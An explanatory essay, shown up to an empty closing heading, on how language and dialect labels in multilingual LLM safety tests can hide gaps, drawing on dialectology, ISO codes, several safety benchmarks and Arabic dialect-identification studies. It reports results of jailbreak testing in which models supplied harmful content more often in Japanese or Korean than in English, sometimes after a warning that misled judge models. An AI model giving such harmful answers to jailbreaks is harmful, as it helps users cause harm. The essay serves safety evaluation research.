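# Why discrete language labels may hide gaps in multilingual safety coverage

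## Language labels, dialects and multilingual safety tests

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or stealing someone's identity. A multilingual safety test checks whether the models also refuse these requests in languages other than English. The results usually appear in a table with one row per language or dialect, and readers can easily assume that a good score applies to everyone who speaks that language or dialect.

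Suppose a developer tests a model in Moroccan Arabic and in Egyptian Arabic, and the model passes both times. Tens of millions of people in Algeria, Tunisia and Libya, which lie between Morocco and Egypt, write everyday messages in forms of Arabic that share some features with Moroccan and others with Egyptian. Neither test directly measures how the model handles those messages. The developer should probably add a test for Tunisian Arabic, but the speech of southern Tunisia shades into that of western Libya, so a smaller gap in coverage would remain.

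### Varieties and dialect chains

A variety is any form of a language that a group of speakers shares, whether people call it a language, a dialect or a standard. The standard variety is the form that schools teach and officials use in writing. For Arabic, this is Modern Standard Arabic, which hardly anyone speaks at home. A label is a name, such as "Arabic" or "Moroccan Arabic", that testers use to group inputs and report results. Labels can hide gaps in safety coverage, largely because people treat each one as if it named a single variety with clear boundaries.

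Many language varieties have no clear boundary between them. In a dialect continuum, neighbouring varieties differ little, but the differences add up with distance until people from the two ends can no longer understand each other. The traditional rural dialects along the Rhine are a textbook example. From the Netherlands to southern Germany, villagers could understand people from the next village, yet speakers of standard Dutch and standard German cannot easily hold a conversation. Villagers on either side of the Dutch-German border used to speak almost identically, but regarded their speech as Dutch or German depending on which side they lived on.

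Schooling, migration and the two national standards have worn this dialect chain away near the border, where the break is now much sharper than in 1850, so in some places the labels now fit better than they did. Elsewhere, such chains are intact. Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, describe Kurdish as a continuum of more than 40 million speakers across several states, who spell it in various ways.

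### Isoglosses and transition zones

Dialectologists map a continuum one feature at a time, drawing a line called an isogloss where one form gives way to another. Going up the Rhine, *ik* ("I") becomes *ich* near Uerdingen, and *maken* ("make") becomes *machen* a little further south, near Benrath. Further upstream, *dorp* ("village") becomes *dorf*, then *dat* ("that") becomes *das*, then *appel* ("apple") becomes *apfel*. The lines fan out over some two hundred kilometres, rather than coinciding at a single border, because each change spread separately and stopped in a different place. Speakers of the traditional dialects between Uerdingen and Benrath say *ich* but also *maken*. If a list has only one label for each side, either label will be wrong about a very common word in these dialects.

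Isoglosses sometimes bundle together, at a mountain range or an old political frontier. A thick bundle marks a real dialect boundary, so named dialects are not arbitrary. But even a single isogloss simplifies the speech it represents. Chambers and Trudgill (1998), in *Transitions*, a chapter of their textbook on dialectology, point out that the sharp line disappears once the map combines several questions or allows a speaker two answers to the same question.

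Neighboring dialects can meet in a transition zone, where features of both occur. England has a well-studied one. Northern speakers use the same vowel in *put* and *putt*, while southern speakers use two different vowels. Trudgill (1986), in *Dialects in Contact*, describes two kinds of variety in the wide area between them. In a mixed dialect, speakers have switched to the southern vowel in some words, kept the northern one in others, and alternate between the two in a few. In a fudged dialect, they use a compromise vowel phonetically between the two.

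| Variety | *put*, *push* | *cup*, *butter* and similar words |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | northern vowel | northern vowel |
| Mixed | northern vowel | northern vowel in some words, southern in others |
| Fudged | northern vowel | often a vowel between the two |
| Southern | same vowel as in the north | southern vowel |

Sampling both neighbouring dialects can turn up the pieces that make up mixed speech, but it will never turn up fudged forms. It will also miss what *Dialects in Contact* calls interdialect, meaning forms that arise from contact between two dialects and originally occurred in neither. One of the cases in *Dialects in Contact* concerns people from Sunndal in Norway who had lived in Oslo for one to five years and had begun to use hybrid words found in neither place. Hybrid words are more worrying than fudged vowels for a test that uses written requests, because they put an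 unfamiliar string of letters in front of the model, while a fudged vowel may not show in the spelling.

### How language codes make a list

Software identifies languages by discrete codes, even where dialects form a continuum. The most widely used codes come from ISO 639, an international standard. ISO's *Code for individual languages and language groups* (2023) includes two-letter codes for major, mostly national languages, three-letter codes intended to cover every individual language, and further codes for language groups. It defines an individual language as the largest set of personal ways of speaking connected by high mutual intelligibility, either directly or through a chain, or a set that people treat as such a unit for social and political reasons. The chain criterion alone would make the whole Dutch and German continuum one language, but the social and political criterion allows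 it to be divided into two.

Intelligibility is an unreliable test even between two people. *Nailing Jello to the Wall*, an essay from Ethnologue, one of the main catalogues of the world's languages, notes that one speaker may understand another without being understood in return. The standard's definition of a variety adds two requirements. A variety must be internally consistent, both in its linguistic features and in some external respect such as region, and it must be identifiable and nameable. The speech of a transition zone can easily fail both requirements.

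Anyone can request a change to the three-letter codes, and a maintenance agency rules on the request after a period of public comment. The ISO 639 Maintenance Agency's *ISO 639/MA Quarterly Newsletter* (2024) lists one proposal to withdraw the code for Nathembo and merge it into Koti as a dialect, and another to create a code for Yamben. If a safety test had reported a separate row for Nathembo, approval of the merger could have removed that row even though nobody's speech had changed. Outsiders sometimes choose the names of languages. In *pending changes to TB languages in ISO 639-3*, a message to a mailing list of linguists, Statezni (2025) explains that a request to rename Ekai Chin was made because the original applicants for its code were outsiders who used the name of one variety in a dialect chain. The community now wants the name Laöktü, which its members share.

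The same speech can also change status. Luxembourgish grew out of a Moselle-Franconian dialect, part of the dialect chain along the Rhine and its tributaries, and linguists long treated it as a variety of German. A 1984 law established it as a language, while Moselle-Franconian across the border in Germany remains a dialect. *Variation is the Norm* (Lutgen, Plum and colleagues, 2026) uses Luxembourgish to illustrate its view of languages and dialects as containers that people draw in a space of variation. Differences in grammar and vocabulary help determine the boundaries, but so do spelling rules, schools, official support and speakers' feelings about their own speech.

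Different lists therefore divide the same speech differently. Ewell (2012), in *'Macrolanguage' versus 'collection'*, quotes the official explanation for Arabic, which has one code in each of two ISO sets and more than 30 in a third. Glottolog, a rival catalogue, counted 7,674 spoken first languages on 2 March 2026, according to its introduction, *About Languoids*, and it also gives codes to dialects. These choices carry over into data collections. *AfroScope* (2026), a framework for identifying African languages in text, takes most of its language codes from Ethnologue. According to its documentation, some closely related varieties, or even distinct languages, may share one label.

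A message also does not always have one right label. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) notes that with very short texts or closely related varieties, the text alone is often not enough to determine the label. Some researchers therefore allow a text to have several labels, or score its "level of dialectness", meaning how far it departs from the standard.

*Languoid, Doculect, and Glossonym* (Good and Cysouw, 2013) distinguishes the name of a language from the varieties it may refer to. A glossonym is a name for a language, a doculect is a variety as recorded in a particular document, and a languoid is any grouping of such varieties, from a dialect to a family. A safety test covers a doculect, the variety recorded in the requests its translators happened to write, but testers report the score under a glossonym. Readers then take the score to apply to a languoid.

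### From a harmful request to a score

A typical test begins with two sets of requests, most often in English. One set asks for things a model should not provide. The other is harmless, and in good tests it includes requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. These guard against a model scoring well by refusing everything.

Translators or translation software then put both sets into each variety on the test's list. This step determines which variety the test covers, and it often gets the least attention. A translator from Casablanca who is asked for Moroccan Arabic will write the Arabic of Casablanca, perhaps drifting towards standard Arabic because people learn to write that form at school. Software may return standard Arabic with a few dialect words, but both versions will be labelled Moroccan Arabic.

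Next the model answers each request, and a person or another model grades the answers. Human graders who know the variety are slow and expensive, so many tests use a judge model, a second language model instructed to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. If the judge model can't interpret the variety accurately, it can classify a harmful answer as nonsense and mark it safe, which wrongly raises the tested model's safety score.

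The last step is counting. For each label, three rates matter most:

- unsafe-response rate = harmful requests that received a harmful answer ÷ all harmful requests
- refusal rate = requests the model declined to answer ÷ all requests in the set
- wrongful-refusal rate = harmless requests the model declined to answer ÷ all harmless requests

On harmful requests, the refusal rate and the unsafe-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model receives 200 harmful requests in some dialect, refuses 150 and gives harmful answers to 10. Its refusal rate is 75% and its unsafe-response rate is 5%. In the other 40 cases, it may have given safe advice, or it may have misread the request and talked about something else. A model that barely understands a dialect can therefore get a low unsafe-response rate without recognising that the requests are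 harmful, and a later version that understands the dialect better could be less safe in it. If the same model refuses 12 of 100 harmless requests, its wrongful-refusal rate is 12%.

### Three kinds of gap

A language variety may have no label of its own. About 300,000 people in the Italian province of South Tyrol mainly speak South Tyrolean German dialects in everyday life, and they increasingly write in them too, for instance on WhatsApp. Platzgummer and colleagues explain that these dialects have no ISO code of their own and fall under Bavarian, which makes it hard even to measure how well a model handles them. A test whose varieties are chosen from the list of ISO codes can never include South Tyrolean as a separate variety. Adding it to the list would close this gap, but someone first has to notice that it is missing.

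A label's average can also hide differences between the varieties it covers. Imagine 1,000 harmful requests filed under one dialect name, 900 in the speech of the capital and 100 in that of a mountain district. If the model answers harmfully 2% of the time in the first group and 40% of the time in the second, it gives 18 plus 40 harmful answers, an overall unsafe-response rate of 5.8%. A developer with a limit of 10% would approve the model. A group's share of the test set may also differ from its share of the population, and can be zero. Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, found gaps of this kind in collections of recorded speech, which are not safety tests but use the same sort of codes. A set labelled Cape Verdean Creole contained only the variety of the southern islands. In another, whose code pointed to Egyptian Arabic, 98.6% of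 the sentences were in Modern Standard Arabic. Reporting results by group would expose the difference between the capital and the mountain district, but it can't show how a model responds to speakers whom the test never sampled.

The region between two labels is harder to deal with, because there may be no name to add and no subgroup to report. Both neighbouring varieties can be on the list, with careful translations and low unsafe-response rates, while people in the transition zone write combinations that neither set of requests contains. A model's behaviour may not change as gradually as speech does along the Rhine, because models learn mostly from text in standard varieties, and the supply of such text follows states and school systems more closely than the gradual change from village to village. Good scores on both sides are therefore not necessarily fair evidence about the middle. The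 labels also don't show how wide the untested stretch is. Estimating that requires a measure of how much varieties differ, which dialectometry tries to provide by adding up many linguistic features.

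## The case for testing by named language and dialect

A multilingual safety test needs translators who know which variety to write in, graders who can read the answers, and some way for the client to check the work. Translators and graders offer their services under names such as Tamil, Swahili or Egyptian Arabic, so a safety team can find Tamil speakers by advertising for them. It can't advertise for speakers of a variety identified only as a point between the dialects of Tunis and Tripoli.

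With named languages, testers can also build matched tests. If translators translate the same 500 requests into Korean and Swahili, a tester can compare two models in Korean, compare one model before and after an update, or compare Korean with English request by request. As long as the translations are faithful, a gap between languages can't be due to one having easier requests.

Labels have a political use too. A Telugu speaker can check a table of results for Telugu and complain if the score is poor or missing. Laws and school systems use the same names, so a regulator can require a test in Telugu and check that the developer ran it. A score for a region of linguistic space might describe some people's speech more accurately, but few of them would know that it applied to them.

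Leaving out the language label also causes problems, because readers can easily take results from an unlabelled English test for facts about a model in any language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 300 publications from language-technology conferences and workshops. Among the safety papers that covered only English, 50.6% never named the language, whereas every paper on other languages did.

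### Writing has sharper borders than speech

Dialect chains exist mainly in speech, but people mostly type to chatbots. Schools teach one spelling, and publishers and phone keyboards reinforce it, often only as far as a state border. The varieties of Persian run from Iran through Afghanistan to Tajikistan, but Tajiks write in Cyrillic, while Iranians and Afghans use an Arabic-derived script. A request in Tajik may sound much like the same request in Iranian Persian, yet the typed versions have no letters in common. A model could plausibly refuse one and answer the other, so it is right to label Iranian Persian and Tajik separately.

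A shared spelling can also make differences in speech irrelevant. People from Leeds and London pronounce *cup* differently but type the same three letters, so one written test covers both.

This argument is much weaker for informal writing. South Tyroleans on WhatsApp have no official spelling for their dialects, and neither do most people who text in spoken Arabic, so their messages can vary as gradually as their speech. How well national labels fit depends on what users type. The same person may use standard Arabic when asking for help with a job application and dialect when asking a private question about drugs.

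### Ten languages, two models

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a large official test of this kind. Singapore led the work, joined by government AI safety institutes and similar offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They published the results in January 2026 but had run the tests by February 2025, on two models that are now old, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. In the results, they call the models only Model A and Model B.

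The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes wanted some languages with plenty of digital text and some with little, and they had native speakers of all ten available. Using native speakers is a sensible way to get reliable translations and grading, but it also means that a language is more likely to be tested if a participating government employs people who speak it.

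A full set contained 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), 148 prompts about private information, and 100 each about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations. Translators, partly using machine translation, produced more than 6,000 new prompts, which native speakers checked. Some languages got only part of the set. The Cantonese test, for example, had about 150 prompts and no jailbreaks.

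A judge model and human graders marked the answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and the human verdict prevailed where they disagreed. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. In the headline results, the rate stayed above 80% for Model A and 60% for Model B, and other languages came within roughly 10 to 15% of English. An unacceptable answer could still be harmless, because acceptable answers also had to be relevant and some of the prompts were harmless.

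The results varied more by type of harm. The models handled jailbreaks worst. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. The Japanese team found that these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. But English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B.

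The Korean results show the value of matched prompts. In 127 cases, the models' answers differed in substance between Korean and English and the attack worked in only one of the two languages, which was Korean in 98 cases and English in 29. If both languages were equally safe, the split should have been close to even. The institutes did only a single run per language, but chance is very unlikely to produce a difference this large.

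The tests needed human graders. The judge model disagreed with them in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the tested model gave a warning but then supplied harmful content, and the judge model accepted the answer. Among 400 Japanese answers from one model, the graders found 81 unacceptable and the judge model only 41, so a fully automatic test would have reported an unacceptable-answer rate of about 10% instead of 20%. For the other model, the judge model caught 11 out of 30. The Japanese graders could see the judge model's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the true gap could be larger.

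### What the ten names covered

The language names in the results are broader than the varieties that were tested. Cantonese has around a dozen spoken dialects and no standard spelling. The Canadian team tested the Hong Kong dialect, written in traditional Chinese characters. Translation software repeatedly produced Mandarin and simplified characters, so a native speaker had to correct its output heavily. The same team tested formal Farsi, although it noted that native speakers might chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. It suggested that future tests look at variation within the language, including among speakers of Dari and Tajik, the closely related varieties of Afghanistan and Tajikistan.

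The models also did not always answer in the language of the prompt. They sometimes shifted towards Indonesian when the prompt was clearly in Malay, even though the two have separate written standards. Indonesian grew out of Malay, which has its own standard forms in Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore. When the prompt was in Cantonese, one model answered entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin another 42% of the time. The Cantonese results therefore provide evidence about requests in Cantonese but very little about answers in it. In Telugu, graders marked many answers as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question.

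Someone who favours labels can reply that none of this counts against naming. Vij and colleagues recorded what each team did, so a careful reader can replace "Cantonese" with "Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters" and "Farsi" with "formal Farsi". Anyone who wants to know about informal Farsi also knows which row to add.

### Four languages in AIR-BENCH Live

If safety training carried over well from English to other languages, it would matter less which languages were on the list. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) provides some evidence that it does, at least for big languages. The study tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, using two prompts per language for each of 335 kinds of risk. One AI model wrote the prompts in English and another translated them. A judge model scored each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive reply, and 0 for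 full compliance.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores only because the companies' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so their scores don't show how the models themselves behave in any language. Across the other 12 models, the average score for all four languages together was just 0.03 lower than the score for English.

That comparison understates the gap, because the four-language average includes English. Since each language had the same number of prompts, the average for the other three is (4 × the overall score − the English score) ÷ 3. This calculation gives the following results:

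| Model | English | Other three languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

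The average fall is still only about 0.04, and most models lost little or nothing. But Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese have firm written standards and enormous amounts of digital text, so they are among the languages where safety training should carry over most easily. Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly even in these languages. Good results in them are weak evidence about Telugu or Kiswahili, and weaker still about dialects. Naphade and colleagues also label the Portuguese prompts only as PT, which does not distinguish Brazilian from European Portuguese.

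The average of 0.49 for Gemini 2.5 Flash could come from scores of 0.49 in each language, or from 0.65 in Spanish and Portuguese and 0.17 in Japanese. Yong and colleagues cite a real case from an earlier study, in which the model Vicuna averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. In the same study, ChatGPT had a better average than Google's PaLM-2 but a worse score in its weakest language. Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the worst language's score along with the average, which requires testers to keep each language's results separate.

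### Which languages the laboratories test

Many developers have not included such results in their own reports, which would be the natural place for them. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranking models whose developers had published system reports by 2025. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in multiple languages.

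A report's list of languages may not refer to safety tests. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers models that classify content according to a policy, and includes results in 14 languages. Those results come from a professionally translated test of general ability, and OpenAI notes that they do not directly assess how well the models classify content. They show that the models can work in those languages, but not that they can catch harmful requests in them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to languages that nobody has tested, since no failures will have been observed in them.

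### Adding more labels

Lists of languages are often criticized as too coarse, and defenders of labels answer that testers can add more. They can split Arabic into Moroccan, Tunisian and so on, or add a row for informal Farsi. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, cites a case from Singapore in which separate rows revealed a gap that a single row for the country would have hidden. WildGuard, a filter that detects harmful content, had an F1 score of 78.89% on Singlish, the local English-based creole, but 2.32% on Tamil. F1 combines how much harmful content a filter catches with how often its alarms are right.

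Testing more languages and dialects costs more money. Translating the institutes' 699 prompts into each of the nearly 30 Arabic varieties with their own ISO code would mean almost 20,000 translations, and the answers would still need grading. Professional translators for RTP-LX, a toxicity test in 28 languages, earned between $19 and $54 an hour. Machine translation is cheaper but can be very unreliable. In LinguaSafe, another test, the Bengali translations started with an error rate of 71%, which further work by language models and people reduced to 12%.

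A more serious problem for this answer is Mustafa and Wu's main conclusion that covering more languages does not by itself ensure that a benchmark captures how people express harm in different cultures. They scored 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, from 0 to 2 on each of nine aspects of design. The safety benchmarks did worst on dialects and code-mixing, the use of two or more varieties in one message or conversation. They averaged 0.44 on this aspect, and 18 of the 27 scored zero, meaning they covered only standard varieties. A developer could add ten languages to one of these benchmarks and still miss the way many people write in all ten.

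Some gaps are in the harms a test covers. IndoSafety, a test for Indonesian languages, includes seven local categories of harm, such as regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. A test based on a standard Western list of harms will leave these out, even if it is translated well into Javanese. Hiring native speakers to write the prompts helps, but doesn't guarantee a balanced sample. AraSafe, an Arabic test, drew on 110 people from eight countries, but about two thirds came from Egypt.

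The 18 out of 27 figure is approximate. When the second author independently rescored 12 of the benchmarks, agreement on dialects and code-mixing was only 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two authors then tightened the definitions and updated the scores, but nobody independently rescored the full set. They also assessed only the benchmarks' design, so the scores don't show whether better designs catch more failures. Still, another review supports the same conclusion. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) found 111 languages across 43 studies, but had to count variants such as Brazilian and European Portuguese as one language because some papers did not specify which they had tested. A long list of languages can therefore leave it unclear which varieties researchers have tested.

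Mustafa and Wu want to keep language labels and recommend reporting separate results for every language by default. Two of the three safety benchmarks with top marks for dialects and code-mixing come from Singapore, which they attribute partly to government investment and to Singlish's status as a recognised national vernacular. The speech between southern Tunisia and western Libya has neither a name nor state support, so it would probably be among the last varieties added to a list of tests unless testers choose varieties by some rule other than public demand.

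## The case for overlapping labels and degrees of dialect

A message from the border between Tunisia and Libya is hard to label mainly because testers must choose a single name for its dialect. If they can label it both Tunisian and Libyan, they can keep the names, which are useful for hiring translators and holding developers to account, without treating the two varieties as separate. They can also score how far the message departs from standard Arabic.

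Keleg's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Improving the Modeling of Arabic Varieties in NLP*, proposes labelling a sentence with the set of regions in which it is valid and a score for its distance from Standard Arabic. The research aims to improve software that identifies Arabic dialects. It shows how much the dialects overlap and how well software recognises them, but not how safely a model answers requests in them.

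### What a single label loses

Suppose a tester collects two messages in Amman and labels both Jordanian Arabic. The messages and scores below are invented. A score of 0 means standard Arabic, and 1 means broad dialect.

| Message | Single label | Labels it could carry | Level of dialectness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *wēn il-miftāḥ?* ("Where is the key?") | Jordanian | Jordanian, Palestinian, Syrian, Iraqi, Saudi, Tunisian and others | 0.4 |
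| *biddi l-miftāḥ hassa* ("I want the key now") | Jordanian | Jordanian, Palestinian | 0.9 |

Someone in Baghdad or Riyadh could type the first message exactly as written. The second is much more local. *Biddi* ("I want") is typical of the Levant, which includes Jordan, Palestine, Syria and Lebanon, but many Syrians and Lebanese use a different word for "now".

If a model mishandles the first message, the results will show a failure in Jordanian but not in Saudi Arabic, even though a Saudi user could send the same text. A Jordanian test set made up mostly of messages like the first could also produce a good score while barely testing the words that set Jordanian speech apart.

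Overlapping labels do make a results table harder to read. A harmful answer to a request labeled both Jordanian and Syrian raises the unsafe-response rate in both rows, so readers can't add up the rows to get a total.

### Errors that were not errors

Single labels made dialect identification software look worse than it was. In *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, Keleg and Magdy (2023) trained a classifier to assign each tweet to one of 18 countries. It matched the official label only about 51% of the time. They recruited one native speaker for each of seven dialects and showed them tweets that the classifier had assigned to their dialect, contrary to the official label. The speakers judged 325 of the 490 tweets, or 66%, to be valid in their dialect. The Saudi speaker accepted 97 out of 132 and the Egyptian speaker 69 out of 93.

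When Keleg and Magdy counted these tweets as correct, the classifier's average F1 score for the seven dialects rose from 0.56 to 0.72. The 66% applies only to the classifier's supposed errors, not to Arabic tweets in general, and it rests on one speaker's judgement per dialect. The figure may be too low, though, because answers of "not sure" counted as "no."

Single labels also limit the accuracy that any classifier can reach. If a sentence is valid in *n* dialects and its label names one of them at random, even an ideal classifier has only a 1 in *n* chance of choosing the same one. The best expected accuracy is therefore

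*p*₁ + *p*₂/2 + *p*₃/3 + …

where *p*ₙ is the share of sentences valid in exactly *n* dialects. If 60% of sentences are valid in one dialect and 40% in two, the ceiling is 80%. Some sentences are valid in far more than two. In a collection of translated travel phrases, the translators for 12 countries all wrote "Where is the station?" in the same way.

These findings helped change NADI (Nuanced Arabic Dialect Identification), an annual competition in which research teams test their software on the same data. From 2020 to 2023, its organisers gave each text a single dialect label. For the fifth competition, described in *NADI 2024* (Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues, 2024), they allowed several labels and added a separate task on the level of dialectness. They collected 1,120 tweets from 14 countries and recruited three native speakers from each of ten countries to rate them all, for about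 $1,700 in total. For each tweet, the raters said whether someone who speaks one of their country's dialects could have written it. A tweet counted as valid in a country if one of that country's raters said yes and at least one other said yes or maybe.

This method makes it easy to extend the list of dialects. To add Libyan Arabic, the organisers would need to ask Libyans about the same tweets, but the existing labels would remain correct. If each tweet had only one label, adding a dialect could mean rechecking every tweet, because Libyan might now be a better choice than Tunisian.

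A user's location can also be a poor guide to dialect. Egyptian raters accepted 71 of 75 dialectal tweets from Egypt, but Tunisian raters accepted only 37 of 75 from Tunisia.

Software still performs poorly at the task. The winning team in 2024 had an average F1 score of only 0.51. *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.69 on an 11-country version of the test, where the best earlier system had 0.55. One reason for the low scores is that the large training sets still have one label per tweet, which trains a classifier to treat a tweet from Iraq as not Jordanian. Mekky and colleagues asked speakers from six countries about tweets that the training data treated as foreign to their dialect. Even among 60 tweets that the classifiers had consistently rejected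 during training, the speakers accepted 12. Testers could use such software to suggest labels for their prompts, but they would need speakers to check the labels.

### How much Arabic dialects overlap

Overlap between Arabic dialects is common. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2025) added raters from Jordan and Saudi Arabia to the NADI data, for a total of 33 raters from 11 countries, which it grouped into five regions. Of the 978 dialectal tweets valid in at least one of these countries, 56% were valid in more than one region, and 116, about 12%, were valid in all five. Only 25% were valid in just one country.

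A tweet's length only weakly predicted the number of countries where it was valid. The correlation was −0.28, where −1 would mean that longer tweets were always valid in fewer countries. Many tweets of 16 to 25 words were valid in several countries, although researchers had often assumed that only very short sentences were ambiguous. The level of dialectness was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.52 when raters judged the level and −0.45 when software estimated it. A tester who wants prompts specific to one dialect should therefore focus more on making them dialectal than on making them longer.

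Adding a few typical words is not enough either. One published list of supposedly distinctive Egyptian words matched 60 of the tweets, but only 36 of those were valid in Egyptian Arabic, and only 21 were valid in no other dialect group. The list included *ḥadd*, which means "someone" in Egypt, but the same spelling means "limit" in standard Arabic, and writers elsewhere use it in that sense.

The overlap is also uneven. Sixty-two tweets were valid in every region except the Maghreb, which the study represented with Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. Only 11 tweets were valid in Yemen alone, although the study treated Yemen as its own region. A test that covers the other regions is probably less informative about the Maghreb than about Yemen.

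Keleg and colleagues left out 72 tweets because they were not accepted as belonging to any of the 11 countries' dialects. These may be the most interesting tweets for safety coverage. A single-label system would have assigned each one to a country. With overlapping labels, a tweet can have no label at all, so testers can see that their list may not cover it.

The original tweets included 75 dialectal ones from Libya, but the study had no Libyan raters. In the NADI data, Tunisian raters accepted eight of the Libyan tweets and Egyptian raters accepted 18. The Tunisian figure may be low partly because location is an unreliable guide to dialect, but neither the Tunisian nor the Egyptian label seems to cover Libya adequately. Overlapping labels can show that a variety is missing, but covering it still requires recruiting its speakers.

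The study also covered only tweets in Arabic script, but many people, especially in the Maghreb, write Arabic in Latin letters and can send such messages to a chatbot. The raters were mostly young and university-educated, so older speakers might accept different sentences.

### From ratings to a score

*ALDi* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2023) introduces the Arabic Level of Dialectness, a measure of how far a sentence departs from standard Arabic. The researchers built it from 127,835 reader comments and article sentences on newspaper websites in Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, each rated by at least three people as standard, a little dialectal, mixed or mostly dialectal. They converted these ratings to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 and averaged them for each text. A comment that two people called standard and one called a little dialectal scored about 0.11. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.63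 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They then trained a language model to predict the score of new sentences. Its typical error was 0.18, compared with 0.49 for a program that could only choose between standard and dialect. An error of 0.18 is more than half the distance between two neighbouring ratings, so the model is better suited to sorting a large set of prompts than to judging a single one. Rewriting a standard negative sentence with Egyptian negation made the score jump from about 0.1 to over 0.9, while an Egyptian passive verb raised it only from 0.05 to 0.36.

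A score can show variation that the name of a dialect hides. The same researchers applied the software to a press event with the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi. All his remarks could be labeled "Egyptian Arabic", but he read a prepared speech in standard Arabic, mixed standard and dialect when answering a question about gas prices, and used more dialect when a journalist asked about human rights.

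Testers could report unsafe-response rates for separate ranges of the score. *Arab Voices* (2026), a study of Arabic speech technology, gives the usual ranges: below 0.11 is standard, 0.11 to 0.44 is slightly dialectal, 0.44 to 0.77 is mixed, and above 0.77 is mostly dialectal. Checking the scores would expose a test set labeled Egyptian that was almost entirely in standard Arabic. But it would miss some dialect sentences, because most writers leave out vowel marks, and without them these sentences look identical to standard ones.

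In *AL-QASIDA*, Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024) combined labels and scores to test whether nine language models could answer in a requested dialect. They multiplied each answer's level of dialectness by a classifier's probability that it was in the right country's dialect. An answer with a level of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5 would score 0.4. Most failures were answers in standard Arabic. One of the researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to use Egyptian Arabic.

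That was a test of ability, but a safety test could use the same method to check whether the answers it grades are in dialect. The method's weakness is that the classifier divides its probability among countries. A sentence equally natural in Syria and Jordan can get at most 0.5 for each, so a perfect answer may look mediocre. Robinson and colleagues therefore also reported a version that adds the probabilities within a region.

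### Raters from different places

The level of dialectness depends partly on who rates it. In the 2025 study, Keleg and colleagues compared ratings of the same tweets by people from different countries. Across 80 tweets valid in both Morocco and Saudi Arabia, the Moroccan scores averaged 0.29 lower than the Saudi scores, nearly a full step on the rating scale.

With only three raters per country, a few unusually strict or lenient people could have caused that gap, so the researchers compared larger groups. Raters from the Maghreb gave scores 0.09 lower than those from Egypt and Sudan, 0.13 lower than those from the Levant, and 0.14 lower than those from Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Yemen. To check whether chance could explain these differences, they shuffled the raters into random groups 50,000 times. In each comparison, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a difference that large, so the raters'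 origins probably affected their scores.

Some dialects may be closer to the standard than others. People may also hear a standard word as dialect if they use it every day. Arabic has two standard words for wine, *khamr* and *khamra*. Egyptians mostly use *khamra* in conversation, so they may rate it as more dialectal. Whatever the cause, a tester who hires Moroccans to rate Moroccan prompts and Saudis to rate Saudi prompts can't assume that a score of 0.7 means the same in both sets. Raters can also disagree about words from other languages. Keleg found that some treated English or French phrases as ordinary colloquial Arabic, while others gave them the highest level of dialectness.

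The labels can also hide disagreement between raters. One of the three Algerian raters lived in the east of the country, where the dialect is closer to Tunisian Arabic than it is elsewhere in Algeria. She accepted some tweets that the other two rejected because they did not know the eastern dialects. Under the voting rule, one yes and two noes made a tweet invalid in Algerian Arabic, which discarded evidence about the kind of border variety that overlapping labels are supposed to help with. The NADI organisers released the individual ratings, so other researchers can recover such cases. Safety testers should also release individual ratings and record where in a country each rater comes from.

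### Distance without direction

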